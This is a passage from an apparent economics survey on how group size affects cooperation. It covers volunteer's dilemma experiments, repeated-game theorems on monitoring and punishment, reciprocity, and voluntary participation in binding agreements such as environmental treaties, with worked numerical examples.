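| Group size | Cost 5: predicted | Cost 5: observed | Cost 8: predicted | Cost 8: observed |
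|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 4.8% | 20% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 39 | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 103 (cost 5) or 92 (cost 8) | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The formula's predictions are accurate for groups of three at the lower cost but poor for large groups. The share of volunteers falls as group size rises from 3 to 15, but it shows no sign of approaching zero in larger groups. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas the formula predicts success only about half the time at the lower cost and about a fifth of the time at the higher one. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so their successes are weak evidence by themselves. The individual decisions are better evidence, since about 100 people chose independently in each of the largest groups.

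In those groups, around 22 of the 103 people volunteered and paid 5 euros each, when one volunteer would have been enough. The groups still earned 90 per cent of what they would have earned with one volunteer each.

Kopányi-Peuker also describes a 1995 experiment by Axel Franzen with 203 participants and groups of 2 to 101. Again, people volunteered more often than the formula predicts, and the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew.

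Noisy decisions could explain part of this. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, apply quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose the better option more often but not always, and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. In a very large group, somebody else will almost certainly volunteer, so volunteering is a mistake that costs c. In the usual version of the model, the share who make it settles at

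1/(1 + e^(c/μ))

where μ measures the amount of noise. This share is above zero, so the chance that nobody volunteers disappears as n grows. Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa (2015), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in a Generalized Volunteer's Dilemma and Step-level Public Goods*, find that the model also describes laboratory data better than Nash equilibrium in games that need several contributors.

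Noise alone probably doesn't explain Kopányi-Peuker's results, however. The amount of noise that produces 21 per cent volunteers at a cost of 5 would produce only about 11 per cent at a cost of 8, but the experiment found 18 per cent. Many volunteers also gave a sensible reason in the questionnaire afterwards, which was that they wanted to be sure of earning something.

*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the largest test, which took place in an online labour market. The researchers hired people to rate 30 online comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone in a team volunteered, every member received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, with no significant difference between sizes. A replication with 2,733 people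 gave almost the same rates. If the extra work had cost everyone the equivalent of half the bonus, the formula would have predicted that 29 per cent would volunteer in teams of 3 and 0.2 per cent in teams of 300.

Some of these workers faced no dilemma, because 27 per cent did the extra work even in a separate condition without a bonus. On balance, such people lose nothing by doing the task, so they would volunteer in a team of any size. This leaves the behaviour of about a quarter of the workers unexplained. They had not overlooked the team size, since 93 per cent of participants remembered it correctly.

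Workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to seem selfish when they expect others to help. The causation could also run the other way, if people who have decided to volunteer assume that others are like them.

The purpose of the work may also matter. In a follow-up with 338 people, the researchers told some of them that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among them, volunteering fell from 72 per cent in teams of 3 to 55 per cent in teams of 30. When the ratings had a scientific use, it fell from 73 to 64 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop. With a sample this small, the difference between the two drops is not large enough to establish that purpose matters.

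Some people want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave 10 dollars to everyone in a group except one unlucky member. Any of the others could offer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would end up with the same amount as the donor. They had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Someone who just wanted the unlucky member to get help should have waited until the last moment in case another person stepped in. Yet between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition.

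The groups in that experiment had at most eight members, but if 15 per cent of people are this eager, a random group of 30 will include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. Eager volunteers can therefore be enough for a task that needs only one person or a few, even if everyone else waits, but they are too few to supply a good that needs contributions from half the group.

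## Can repeated dealings sustain cooperation among many people?

People who deal with one another repeatedly, with no known last round, can respond to free riding by changing what they do next. The discount factor (δ) measures how much weight a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the probability that another round takes place.

### When everyone sees who contributed

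A simple way to sustain cooperation is grim trigger, a strategy in which everybody contributes until somebody fails to, and nobody contributes after that. In the earlier linear game with four players and a total return of 2.4, each earns 24 a round while all contribute. Someone who defects earns 28 in that round and 10 in every later one, so she gains 4 once and then loses 14 a round. Those later losses are worth 14 × δ/(1 − δ) to her now, which is at least as much as the 4 she gains if δ is at least about 0.22.

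For any group size, full contribution is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

With r fixed at 2.4, this threshold is 0.36 in a group of 12 and 0.41 in a group of 100, and it never exceeds 1/r, or 0.42. With the private return fixed at 0.6, the threshold falls as the group grows, and it is below 0.01 in a group of 100. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, although nobody contributing is still an equilibrium.

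Economists call general results of this kind folk theorems. They show that, for a fixed group size n, players who are patient enough and learn enough about what others did can sustain almost any outcome that makes everyone better off than not cooperating.

### When people make mistakes

Now suppose that each person who means to contribute fails to do so 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because a payment goes astray. The probability of a round without a failure is 0.96 with four people, 0.37 with 100 and about 0.00004 with 1,000. Under grim trigger, cooperation in a group of 100 would last less than two rounds on average. No one, however patient, would then want to contribute, because each unit she contributes costs her 0.98 units and protects future cooperation worth at most 0.81 units to her.

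The group could be more forgiving and stop cooperating only when the number of failures in a single round reaches some limit. The next table gives the limit at which cooperation requires the least patience, again with r at 2.4.

| n | Failures that end cooperation | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 172 | 0.9999999999992 |

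In a group of 10,000, about 100 people fail to contribute by accident in a typical round. If cooperation ends when failures reach a limit near 100, accidents will soon end it. If the limit is as high as 172, one person's choice almost never decides whether the group reaches it, so she has a reason to contribute only if she cares about payoffs around a trillion rounds away.

Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) proved early limit theorems about this problem, and Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000, 2001) extended them. As Sugaya and Wolitzky explain, these papers hold δ fixed and let n grow. One person's effect on what the group observes then becomes negligible, and play becomes approximately myopic, meaning that people on average would gain almost nothing by switching to the action with the highest payoff in the current round. Green and Sabourian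 had to assume that a small change in the mix of actions only slightly changes what the group observes. This assumption always holds when people make independent mistakes, like the stray payments.

The folk theorems and the limit theorems reach opposite conclusions because the folk theorems hold group size n fixed as people become ever more patient, while the limit theorems hold patience fixed as the group becomes ever larger. Neither set of theorems covers a large group of patient people.

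### How much the group has to know

Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and information vary together. In their model, each person's choice leads to an individual outcome, with some independent chance of error, and the group then sees a public signal that depends on everyone's outcomes. They measure the signal's quality by its channel capacity (C), a concept from information theory. This is the most the signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the individual outcomes, whatever pattern of behaviour produced them.

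One can measure C in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In a group of 1,000, an announcement of whether anybody failed to contribute carries at most one bit. An announcement of the number of contributors carries at most about 10 bits, since the number can range from 0 to 1,000. A full list of who contributed can carry up to 1,000 bits.

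The main theorem is that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)n/C is large. In any Nash equilibrium, the average amount that people could gain by doing what pays best in the current round is at most

K × √(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n)

where K depends on the error rate and the range of possible payoffs. In a large group with a fixed total return, a contributor could gain almost a whole unit for each unit she withheld. If the average gain has to be small, few people can be contributing.

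The proof uses two facts about information and one about patience. A person's choice affects the signal only through her own outcome, so it can have a large effect only if the signal reveals a lot about her. When errors are independent, the signal's information about each person, summed over all n people, is at most C, so the average per person is at most C/n.

Patience makes each bit of information more useful, but less than in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Suppose that the group reviews a person's record every 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or every 100 rounds if δ is 0.99. Chance variation in her record between reviews is proportional to the square root of 100, so a single defection has only about a one in ten chance of deciding the result. She may lose 100 times what she could gain in one round if the review is bad, but the expected punishment for one defection is only about ten times that gain. Earlier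 papers allowed for the full factor of 100, so they could rule out cooperation only in much larger groups.

This table gives (1 − δ)n/C when δ is 0.99:

| What the group learns each round | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anybody failed to contribute | at least 10 | at least 10,000 |
| How many contributed | at least 1 | at least 500 |
| Who contributed | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The theorem doesn't give an exact cutoff, but if people see only a total, such as the fish left in a lake, they must be more patient in larger groups to sustain cooperation. If they see a separate record for each person, as with seller ratings on eBay, C grows in proportion to n and the required patience need not change much.

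The theorem assumes that payoffs stay within a fixed range as n grows, which is true with a fixed total return. With a fixed private return, the stakes grow with the group, so the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation. It also assumes that errors are independent, at least across small groups of people. The theorem limits only the average temptation, so it allows cooperation that depends on a few people resisting large temptations. For example, if a thousand buyers deal with one seller who may cut quality, they need to watch only the seller.

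### Random audits and collective punishment

A group can sustain cooperation without watching everyone all the time. Suppose that each round it inspects each person with a fixed probability and publishes what it finds. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this is enough for patient players if (1 − δ)n log(n)/C is small. This condition matches the impossibility result except for the factor log(n).

If the group audits 5 per cent of its members each round, 1 − δ has to be small compared with 0.007 when n is 1,000 and compared with 0.004 when n is 1,000,000. Members of a group a thousand times larger therefore need to be only about twice as patient. But if the group can carry out only 50 audits a round at either size, 1 − δ has to be about 2,000 times smaller in the larger group. The model leaves out who does the audits and who pays for them.

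In the proof, each person has a running account that rises or falls only when she is audited. The rarer the audits, the larger the penalty for a fault must be, to make up for the times nobody checks. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long stretch of rounds, so the group can settle the accounts by treating each person slightly better or worse in the next stretch. Occasionally an account moves too far for the group to settle, which disrupts cooperation for everyone until the stretch ends. This is more likely to happen to at least one account when there are more of them, and the factor log(n) comes from guarding against it.

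Punishing everyone together works far less well. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider equilibria in which everyone's prospects rise and fall together, as when a cartel responds to cheating with a price war. Cooperation is then impossible unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to n, which explains the jump between 1,000 and 10,000 people in the table of failures. Knowing who defected doesn't help, because the group doesn't use that information to single anyone out.

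The best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of good outcomes falls below some limit. It must satisfy two conditions:

- The chance that one defection triggers the punishment, multiplied by the size of the punishment, must exceed the gain from defecting.
- The chance that the punishment happens anyway, multiplied by its size, must not use up the benefits of cooperation.

One defection must therefore raise the chance of punishment by a large enough fraction of its existing level. With a million people and a 1 per cent error rate, a limit set at the average number of failures triggers punishment about half the time, and one more defection raises that chance by only 0.4 percentage points. To deter someone who gains one unit by defecting, the punishment would have to make each person lose about 250 units. Each person would then lose about 125 units a round on average, to protect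 cooperation worth at most 1.4 units. A higher limit improves the ratio, but only by making punishment so rare that it has to be astronomically severe.

Hume's two neighbours could rely on the threat of abandoning the whole project, but a group of a thousand could not. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel with more than 7,000 members, instead monitors each producer's sales and can fine rule-breakers or impound their syrup.

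### Cooperation among strangers

Sometimes people meet in small groups that change every round, and they don't know whom they are meeting. A defector's victims cannot find her again, but they can defect against whomever they meet next. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this can sustain cooperation in the two-person prisoner's dilemma. Each person cooperates until she meets a defector, then defects against everyone. Defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it, and this prospect deters people from defecting first.

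Kandori's result weakens as the population grows. At first the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so defection takes about 10 rounds to spread through 1,000 people and about 20 to spread through a million. For any fixed δ, once the population is large enough, the punishment comes too late to deter anyone. In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) kept the population at 12 and changed how many people met at a time. Full cooperation paid each person 1 at every group size, and defecting always added the same bonus to a person's payoff.

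When δ is 0.75, cooperation can survive a bonus of up to 0.40 if people meet in pairs, 0.53 in threes and 0.65 in sixes. Larger meetings make cooperation easier because a defection spreads to more people at once. The bonus also has a lower limit, because someone who has met a defector must be willing to defect in turn instead of trying to slow the spread. That limit falls from 0.19 in pairs to 0.004 in sixes.

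Duffy and Xie tested this with 93 students. Most were the only human in a population with 11 robots, and they knew that the robots used the contagious strategy. With a bonus of 0.5, students cooperated 80 per cent of the time in groups of six and 36 per cent in pairs. With a bonus of 0.6, they cooperated 80 per cent of the time in groups of six and 44 per cent in groups of three. These results fit the theory well.

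In groups of six with a bonus of 0.5, replacing robots with people reduced cooperation to 42 per cent when the population included two humans, and to between 6 and 10 per cent when it included six. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but each student now had to guess whether the other humans would follow the same strategy.

A single person who always defects is enough to set off a contagion of defection. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that no other strategy solves this problem in a large anonymous population. If each player has some small independent chance of being a committed defector, cooperation disappears as the population grows, no matter how patient the others are or how accurately they observe one another's actions.

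If a rational player copies a committed defector, the population looks as if it had one more committed defector. In a large population, 1,001 committed defectors are almost as likely as 1,000, so nobody can detect the copying. In equilibrium, rational players must not gain by copying, so committed defectors cannot earn much more than rational players do. But committed defectors do earn more whenever rational players cooperate, so rational players must rarely cooperate.

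Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a committed defector, the theorem implies that rational players cooperate at most about half the time in a population of 1,000 and at most about 5 per cent of the time in one of 100,000. The same argument applies to a public goods game in which people cannot single anyone out.

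People who recognise their partners can do better, because each pair can run its own grim trigger and cut off defectors. However, any two people in a group of 1,000 meet only once in 999 rounds on average, so the patience they need grows in proportion to group size.

When contributions benefit everyone, recognising people is not always enough to sustain cooperation. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that cooperation in large groups requires a way to push a defector's payoff below the population average. Voluntary rewards for contributors cannot do this, because someone who neither contributes nor helps pay for the rewards still enjoys the public good and ends up better off than average. Fines that a free rider cannot refuse can make cooperation possible again, as can a rich outsider who is known to be rational and pays each person for contributing.

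### The evolution of reciprocity

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made an evolutionary argument against reciprocity in large groups. They imagined a population whose members meet in random groups and play a repeated dilemma. Some always defect, while reciprocators contribute at first and continue only if enough of the others do. When reciprocators are rare, they are almost never in a group with enough others like them.

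The simplest case is the strictest reciprocator, who stops as soon as anyone fails to contribute. If p is the share of reciprocators in the population, the chance that all of her n − 1 partners are reciprocators is p^(n−1). In the linear game, reciprocators earn more than defectors if p is above a tipping point of

[(1 − m)(1 − δ)/((r − 1)δ)]^(1/(n−1))

With r at 2.4 and δ at 0.9, the tipping point is 32 per cent in groups of four, 73 per cent in groups of ten and 97 per cent in groups of 100. Reciprocity can still be stable in a large group once nearly everyone practises it, but it is hard to see how it would get started.

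Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara replied in 2009 that this argument assumes an infinitely large population. In a finite one, luck can carry a few reciprocators past the tipping point. They asked when a single reciprocator's descendants are more likely to take over than they would be by luck alone. If selection is weak and the population is large compared with the groups, the tipping point has to be below

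[2/(n(n + 1))]^(1/(n−1))

This is one-third for pairs, 46 per cent for groups of four, 64 per cent for groups of ten and 92 per cent for groups of 100. In the example, selection therefore favours reciprocators in groups of four but not in groups of ten or 100. Longer relationships could satisfy the condition, but people in groups of ten would have to interact for about 31 rounds on average, and people in groups of 100 for about 3,500. The required number of rounds grows roughly with the square of n, whereas keeping the tipping point at one-third would require it to grow exponentially. The reply makes reciprocity in moderately large groups more plausible, but even when selection favours a lone reciprocator, her descendants will usually die out.

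### Experiments with no known last round

The formula for the tipping point also shows how much trust cooperation requires. Suppose someone is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and believes that each of the others will play grim trigger with probability p. She should choose grim trigger only if p is above the tipping point. Economists call the range of beliefs below that point the basin of attraction of always defecting. In two-person experiments, people cooperate less when this range is larger.

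*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to larger groups and tests it with 2, 4 and 10 players. In the game it uses, cooperating pays off only if everyone else cooperates. When δ is 0.75 and a lone cooperator loses as much as she would gain from full cooperation, a player in a pair needs to be at least 33 per cent confident that her partner will cooperate. In a group of ten, she needs to be 88 per cent confident in each of the others, if their choices are independent. If she expects them all to make the same choice, 33 per cent is enough at any group size. The measure predicted cooperation well among experienced players, but less well in first encounters.

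In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) designed payoffs so that group size would not change the lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium. In the basic version, everyone earned points at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. The 142 participants played 21 games each, in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. They could change their choices at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

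When people could only cooperate or defect, they cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine, with a steady decline in between. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate. Between the first seven games and the last seven, the cooperation rate rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more showed no such improvement and hardly ever reached full cooperation.

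Since the lowest δ was the same at every size, this decline probably reflects doubts about what others would do. In the basic version, a player in a pair needed less than 1 per cent confidence in her partner, while a player in a group of nine needed about 45 per cent confidence in each of the others. Letting people choose intermediate levels of cooperation made them cooperate much less, although it could have let them build trust gradually.

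Players could see what share of their group was cooperating, but in groups of three or more they could not see who had defected. They could therefore punish a defector only by punishing everyone, which theory predicts will work worst in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest testing whether punishing individuals works better, even when the group knows little about what each person did.

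## Why do people stay out of an agreement that would bind its members?

Punishing individual free riders requires a body with the authority to do it, such as the Quebec syrup federation. A group without such a body could try to create one by contract. Everyone would be better off if everyone signed, but a rational person may still refuse, because the agreement produces a public good that people who don't sign also enjoy.

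A commitment institution is an arrangement that forces its members, and only its members, to contribute. Economists use a participation game to study how such arrangements form. In this game, people first decide whether to join, and those who join then agree on terms and carry them out.

### Okada's game

In the 1993 paper, Okada adds negotiations to the n-person prisoner's dilemma. The game has three stages:

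1. Each person decides independently whether to take part in the negotiations.
2. The participants negotiate over whether to create an enforcement agency and how heavily it will punish a member who defects.
3. Everyone chooses whether to cooperate. The agency can punish only its members.

In the third and final stage, outsiders defect because nobody can punish them, and members cooperate if the punishment outweighs the gain from defecting. In the second stage, the participants have a reason to create the agency if there are enough of them. The outcome therefore depends on how many people take part. Okada finds that each person's probability of taking part falls steadily as the group size n grows and converges to zero.

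*Social Development Promoted by Cooperation* (Okada, 1999) presents a related model that describes the agency in more detail. One participant, chosen at random, becomes the enforcement agent. The agent takes no further part in the dilemma and lives on a wage that the other members pay in equal shares. The organisation forms only if every participant approves it.

Suppose the earlier group of four, with 10 units each and a total return of 2.4, hires one of its members as an agent for a wage of 10. Two contributors would each receive 12 from the common account and pay 5 towards the wage, so they would do worse than with no agreement. Three contributors would do better, since each would receive 18 and pay 3.33. The agreement therefore fails if any of the four stays out. In a group of 12 with the same total return, six contributors and an agent are enough, so five people can hope to benefit without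 contributing.

### When joining pays

Later versions of the game leave out the agent and simply assume that members keep their commitments. Suppose that each person starts with w, and that a member must contribute all of it and also pay a fee f. If an agreement with s members takes effect and outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are:

member: msw − f

outsider: w + msw

Without an agreement, everyone keeps w. The smallest profitable coalition (s*) is the smallest number of members for whom msw − f is greater than w. With w at 10, f at 1 and m at 0.6, two members earn 11 each, so s* is 2, and each outsider earns 22.

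Suppose also that the participants go ahead whenever there are at least s* of them. If fewer than s* − 1 others join, a person's decision to join makes no difference, because the agreement fails and binds nobody. If exactly s* − 1 others join, she is pivotal and gains ms*w − f − w by joining. If s* or more others join, the agreement takes effect without her, and she loses w + f − mw by joining, since she gives up her endowment and the fee and gets back only the private return on her own contribution.

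In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, these gains and losses balance:

(ms*w − f − w) × P(exactly s* − 1 others join) = (w + f − mw) × P(at least s* others join)

In the group of four, the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 5. Exactly one of the other three joins with probability 3p(1 − p)², and at least two join with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The equation gives p = 0.16, so the chance that two or more of the four join is 12 per cent.

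*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) adapts Okada's game to a fixed total return, using these payoffs and groups of 4, 8 and 12. The next table gives the symmetric equilibrium for those groups and for a group of 100, with the results when the private return stays at 0.6 for comparison.

| n | s* with r = 2.4 | Probability of joining | Chance of an agreement | s* with m = 0.6 | Probability of joining | Chance of an agreement |
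|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.16 | 12% | 2 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 2 | 0.06 | 7% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.04% | 2 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 100 | 46 | 0.003 | practically zero | 2 | 0.004 | 5% |

The probability of joining approaches zero in both cases, but for different reasons. With a fixed total return, the gain from being pivotal shrinks as the group grows. One more member raises each member's payoff by only mw, which is 24/n here. Because s* − 1 members are too few to come out ahead, s* members can each gain at most that amount. In the group of 100 they gain 0.04 each, while someone who joins unnecessarily loses 10.76. People will take that risk only if the agreement is extremely unlikely to succeed without them. The expected number who join never rises much above two, while the number needed keeps growing.

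With a fixed private return, the gain and the loss stay at 1 and 5 as the group grows. But a larger group contains more people who might make one's own membership unnecessary, so each person must join less often for the expected gain and the expected loss to balance. The expected number who join levels off at about 0.35, and the chance of an agreement at 5 per cent.

In this second case, the probability falls at every step, as in Okada's result. With a fixed total return, the probability does not fall steadily, because s* has to be a whole number. It is 0.16 in a group of four, 0.41 in a group of five and 0.12 in a group of six. In the group of five, two members would lose by going ahead on their own, but three would gain 3.4 each, so being pivotal is worth more than in a group of four or six.

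The agreement game has no tipping point, unlike the game of clearing a fallen tree. A person who joins an agreement that fails loses nothing, so joining is better than staying out whenever others join with a positive probability below the equilibrium level.

### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

The same game has equilibria in which exactly s* people join for certain. No member leaves, because the agreement would then collapse, and no outsider joins, because the agreement works without her.

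In these equilibria, the share of cooperators need not vanish as the group grows. With a fixed total return, s*/n is roughly (w + f)/(rw), so about 46 per cent of people join at any group size. Large groups have more to gain from cooperation with a fixed private return of 0.6, but s* then stays at two, and the share falls to 2 per cent in a group of 100. The two members earn 11 each and everyone else earns 22, whereas each person would earn 599 if everyone joined.

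There are more equilibria if participants can turn down a profitable agreement. Okada's *Cooperation and Institution in Games* (2015) describes a result from a 2009 paper with Michael Kosfeld and Arno Riedl. For any number from s* to n, there is an equilibrium in which exactly that many people join. For instance, all 12 members of a group may join because each expects the others to abandon the agreement if she stays out. There is also always an equilibrium with no agreement, because when approval has to be unanimous, nobody can save an agreement that she expects others to reject.

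The threat to abandon the agreement is not very credible. If 11 of the 12 turn up, each will earn 21 by going ahead and only 10 by refusing. Allowing only strict equilibria, in which each person has a single best choice at every stage, rules out such threats, and exactly s* people then join. But this requirement also excludes every mixed equilibrium, because people randomise only when they are indifferent, so it gives little reason to prefer the equilibria with s* members to Okada's limit result.

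Resentment could make the threat credible. Detemple and Kosfeld consider people who dislike earning less than others, and reduce these people's payoffs by a multiple of the average amount by which others are ahead of them. In the group of four, someone will reject an agreement with one free rider if this multiple is above 1.9. In the group of 12, it must be above 11, because an agreement with 11 of 12 members covers a larger share of the group than one with three of four, which makes it more profitable, and because a single free rider adds less to the average gap. If at least two people are that resentful, nobody can stay out without causing a veto, and universal membership becomes an equilibrium. Although the threshold is much higher in the larger group, a larger group is also more likely to contain a few people who meet it.

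The usual argument for the symmetric equilibrium is that identical people have no obvious way to decide who joins, just as the neighbours had no obvious way to decide who clears the tree. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, add that real negotiations are uncertain, and they cite the American negotiator Richard Benedick, who objects to academic models that treat the outcome as mechanical. They also use John Harsanyi's argument that a mixed equilibrium can make sense without anyone choosing at random. If people differ slightly in ways that only they know, each may have a definite preference while the others can only assign a probability to what that person will do.

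Evolutionary reasoning supports the symmetric equilibrium too, at least among strangers. If people meet in random groups and cannot tell who is supposed to do what, the share who join settles at p, as the share of callers did in the telephone game.

Okada's limit is less convincing for people who can talk to one another first than for people who decide separately. A group that can talk could draw lots for s* places, and the result would be self-enforcing, because each person drawn would know that the agreement would fail without her. In the group of 12, such a draw gives each person 16.5 on average, compared with just over 10 in the symmetric equilibrium. The members would still have to trust one another to accept the result, and a person who doubts that the other five will join loses little by staying out. Even so, a group with this much to gain would probably find a better method than having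 each person join independently at random.

### Perfect bargaining with imperfect attendance

The same difficulty affects the Coase theorem, a much broader claim that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if agreements cost nothing to make and enforce. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that a truly voluntary agreement must leave people free to stay away from the bargaining. In their model, people first decide independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without friction over whether to provide a public good.

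Suppose a good costs 25, is worth 10 to each person, and is paid for equally by those who participate. Three participants will buy it, since each pays 8.33, but two will not. If the group has only three members, all of them take part. In a group of four, each member can hope that the other three will buy it without her, and the chance that the group gets the good in the symmetric equilibrium drops to 23 per cent. It is 6 per cent in a group of ten and about 3 per cent in a very large one. Although participants bargain without mistakes and each extra person makes the good more valuable to the group, it often goes unbought because too few people take part.

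Dixit and Olson find that outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. If attending the meeting in the example costs 0.05, or half a per cent of what the good is worth to each person, the only symmetric equilibrium in a very large group is for nobody to attend.

Paltseva and Ellingsen reach a similar conclusion in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, using a more general model of contract negotiations. With two people, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient, but with more than two people and voluntary participation, in some situations all such equilibria are inefficient.

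### Efficient schemes that people avoid

From the 1970s on, economists designed rules for collecting contributions under which selfish people provide the efficient amount of a public good. Many of these rules produce a Lindahl allocation, in which each person faces her own price for the good and, at these prices, everyone wants the same amount of it. The designs typically assumed that everyone would take part.

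Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, show that people may prefer to stay out of an agreement that would bind them. In one of their examples, one person has wealth of 10 and the other has 20. Both people have the same kind of utility function as the donors in Andreoni's model, with α at 0.5 for the poorer person and 0.7 for the richer one.

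If both take part, the poorer person gives 5 and the richer one gives 6, for a total of 11. If the poorer person stays out, she keeps all 10, and the richer one still gives 6. Her utility is then 7.7, compared with 7.4 if she joins. The richer person's utility is also higher from staying out, at 13.2 rather than 13.0. Each would therefore stay out if she expected the other to take part.

Saijo and Yamato prove that the conditions under which everybody wants to join become narrower as the group grows and eventually vanish. When people are identical, universal participation is an equilibrium in a pair if α is at most 0.5. In a group of ten, α can be at most about 0.03, which means each person would have to want to spend about 97 per cent of their wealth on the public good. In a group of 100, α must be below 0.002.

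This result is narrower than Okada's because it shows only that at least one person will want to leave if everyone else stays. Half the group might still join.

Wakayama and Yamato ask whether an efficient scheme attracts more people than voluntary giving. They compare the symmetric equilibria of two participation games. In one, members follow a scheme that is efficient for them as a group. In the other, each member chooses her own gift after seeing who has joined. People who stay out give nothing in either game.

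Suppose everyone has wealth of 10 and α is 0.7. In a pair, each person joins the efficient scheme with probability 0.95 and the voluntary one with probability 0.90. In larger groups, people are more likely to join the voluntary scheme. With ten people, the probabilities are 0.19 for the efficient scheme and 0.24 for the voluntary one. In a very large group, about 1.9 people on average join the efficient scheme and about 2.5 join the voluntary one.

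The efficient scheme always requires 3 units from each member, however many others have joined. In the voluntary scheme, each member gives less as membership grows, so someone who joins and finds that she was not needed loses much less than she would in the efficient scheme.

A scheme with more members can be worse, because each member may give less. In this example, the efficient scheme provides 5.6 units on average in a very large group, compared with 3.3 for the voluntary one. Wakayama and Yamato find that voluntary giving, which asks less of members, can provide more of the good and leave people better off, but only if the group is large enough and people value the good highly enough.

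### Why the treaties in these models stay small

Countries face an especially pure form of the participation problem because no higher authority can make them sign an environmental treaty. A simple model by Scott Barrett, which Hong and Karp build on, has n identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of c, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, with c between 1 and n. A treaty requires its members to cut only if cutting benefits them as a group, which takes at least c members. This is the linear game with a fixed private return of 1/c and no fee.

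If c is 3.2, four countries sign and the rest stay out, whether the world has ten countries or 200. The treaty achieves 4/n of the possible gains. If cutting pollution becomes cheaper and c falls to 1.5, the world has more to gain from cooperation, but the stable treaty shrinks to two members. This is why many economists have concluded that treaties achieve least when the possible gains are largest.

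Hong and Karp study the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the same model. They prove that each country's probability of joining falls toward zero as n grows, while the expected number of members approaches a finite limit. If c is 3.2 and n is very large, the expected number is about 1.1, and the chance that at least four countries sign is 3 per cent. Whenever c is above 2, the mixed equilibrium has fewer members on average than the equilibrium in which a definite set of countries signs.

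Participation in the mixed equilibrium does, however, approach 100 per cent as c approaches 1, because a country then loses almost nothing by joining unnecessarily. With 20 countries and c at 1.005, about 6.5 countries join on average, compared with two in the other equilibrium. But for half of the 20 countries to join, the cost can exceed the country's own benefit by no more than 0.0036 per cent.

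Treaties also stay small in models without an all-or-nothing threshold. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, review a model in which each extra unit of pollution cut costs more than the last. Suppose a country that cuts pollution by *a* units bears a cost of *a*²/2 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *a*. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with *s* members, each member cuts *s* units because the members count the benefit to all of them.

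If one of four members leaves, its own costs fall from 8 to 0.5, a saving of 7.5. The remaining three cut by 3 units each instead of 4, so the four countries' total cuts fall from 16 to 10. The leaver loses only 6 from this, so it leaves. If one of three members leaves, it saves 4 and loses 4, so it has no reason to leave. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members. This limit doesn't depend on the number of countries in the world, so the share who sign falls to zero as that number grows. If costs rise even more steeply, the treaty has only two members, but if they rise gently enough, it can include everyone.

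Karp and Sakamoto argue that countries can escape these small treaties if they can renegotiate. In their model, any country can reopen negotiations at the start of each period, which dissolves the existing treaty and replaces it with one whose members nobody can predict. Members of a small treaty have little to lose by reopening it, since they may be outsiders next time or end up in a larger treaty. Members of a large treaty may prefer to keep it.

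The linear game with 12 players, a total return of 2.4 and a discount factor of 0.9 can illustrate this. A six-member agreement pays its members 11 and outsiders 22. A ten-member agreement pays 19 and 30. The larger agreement can last if two conditions hold:

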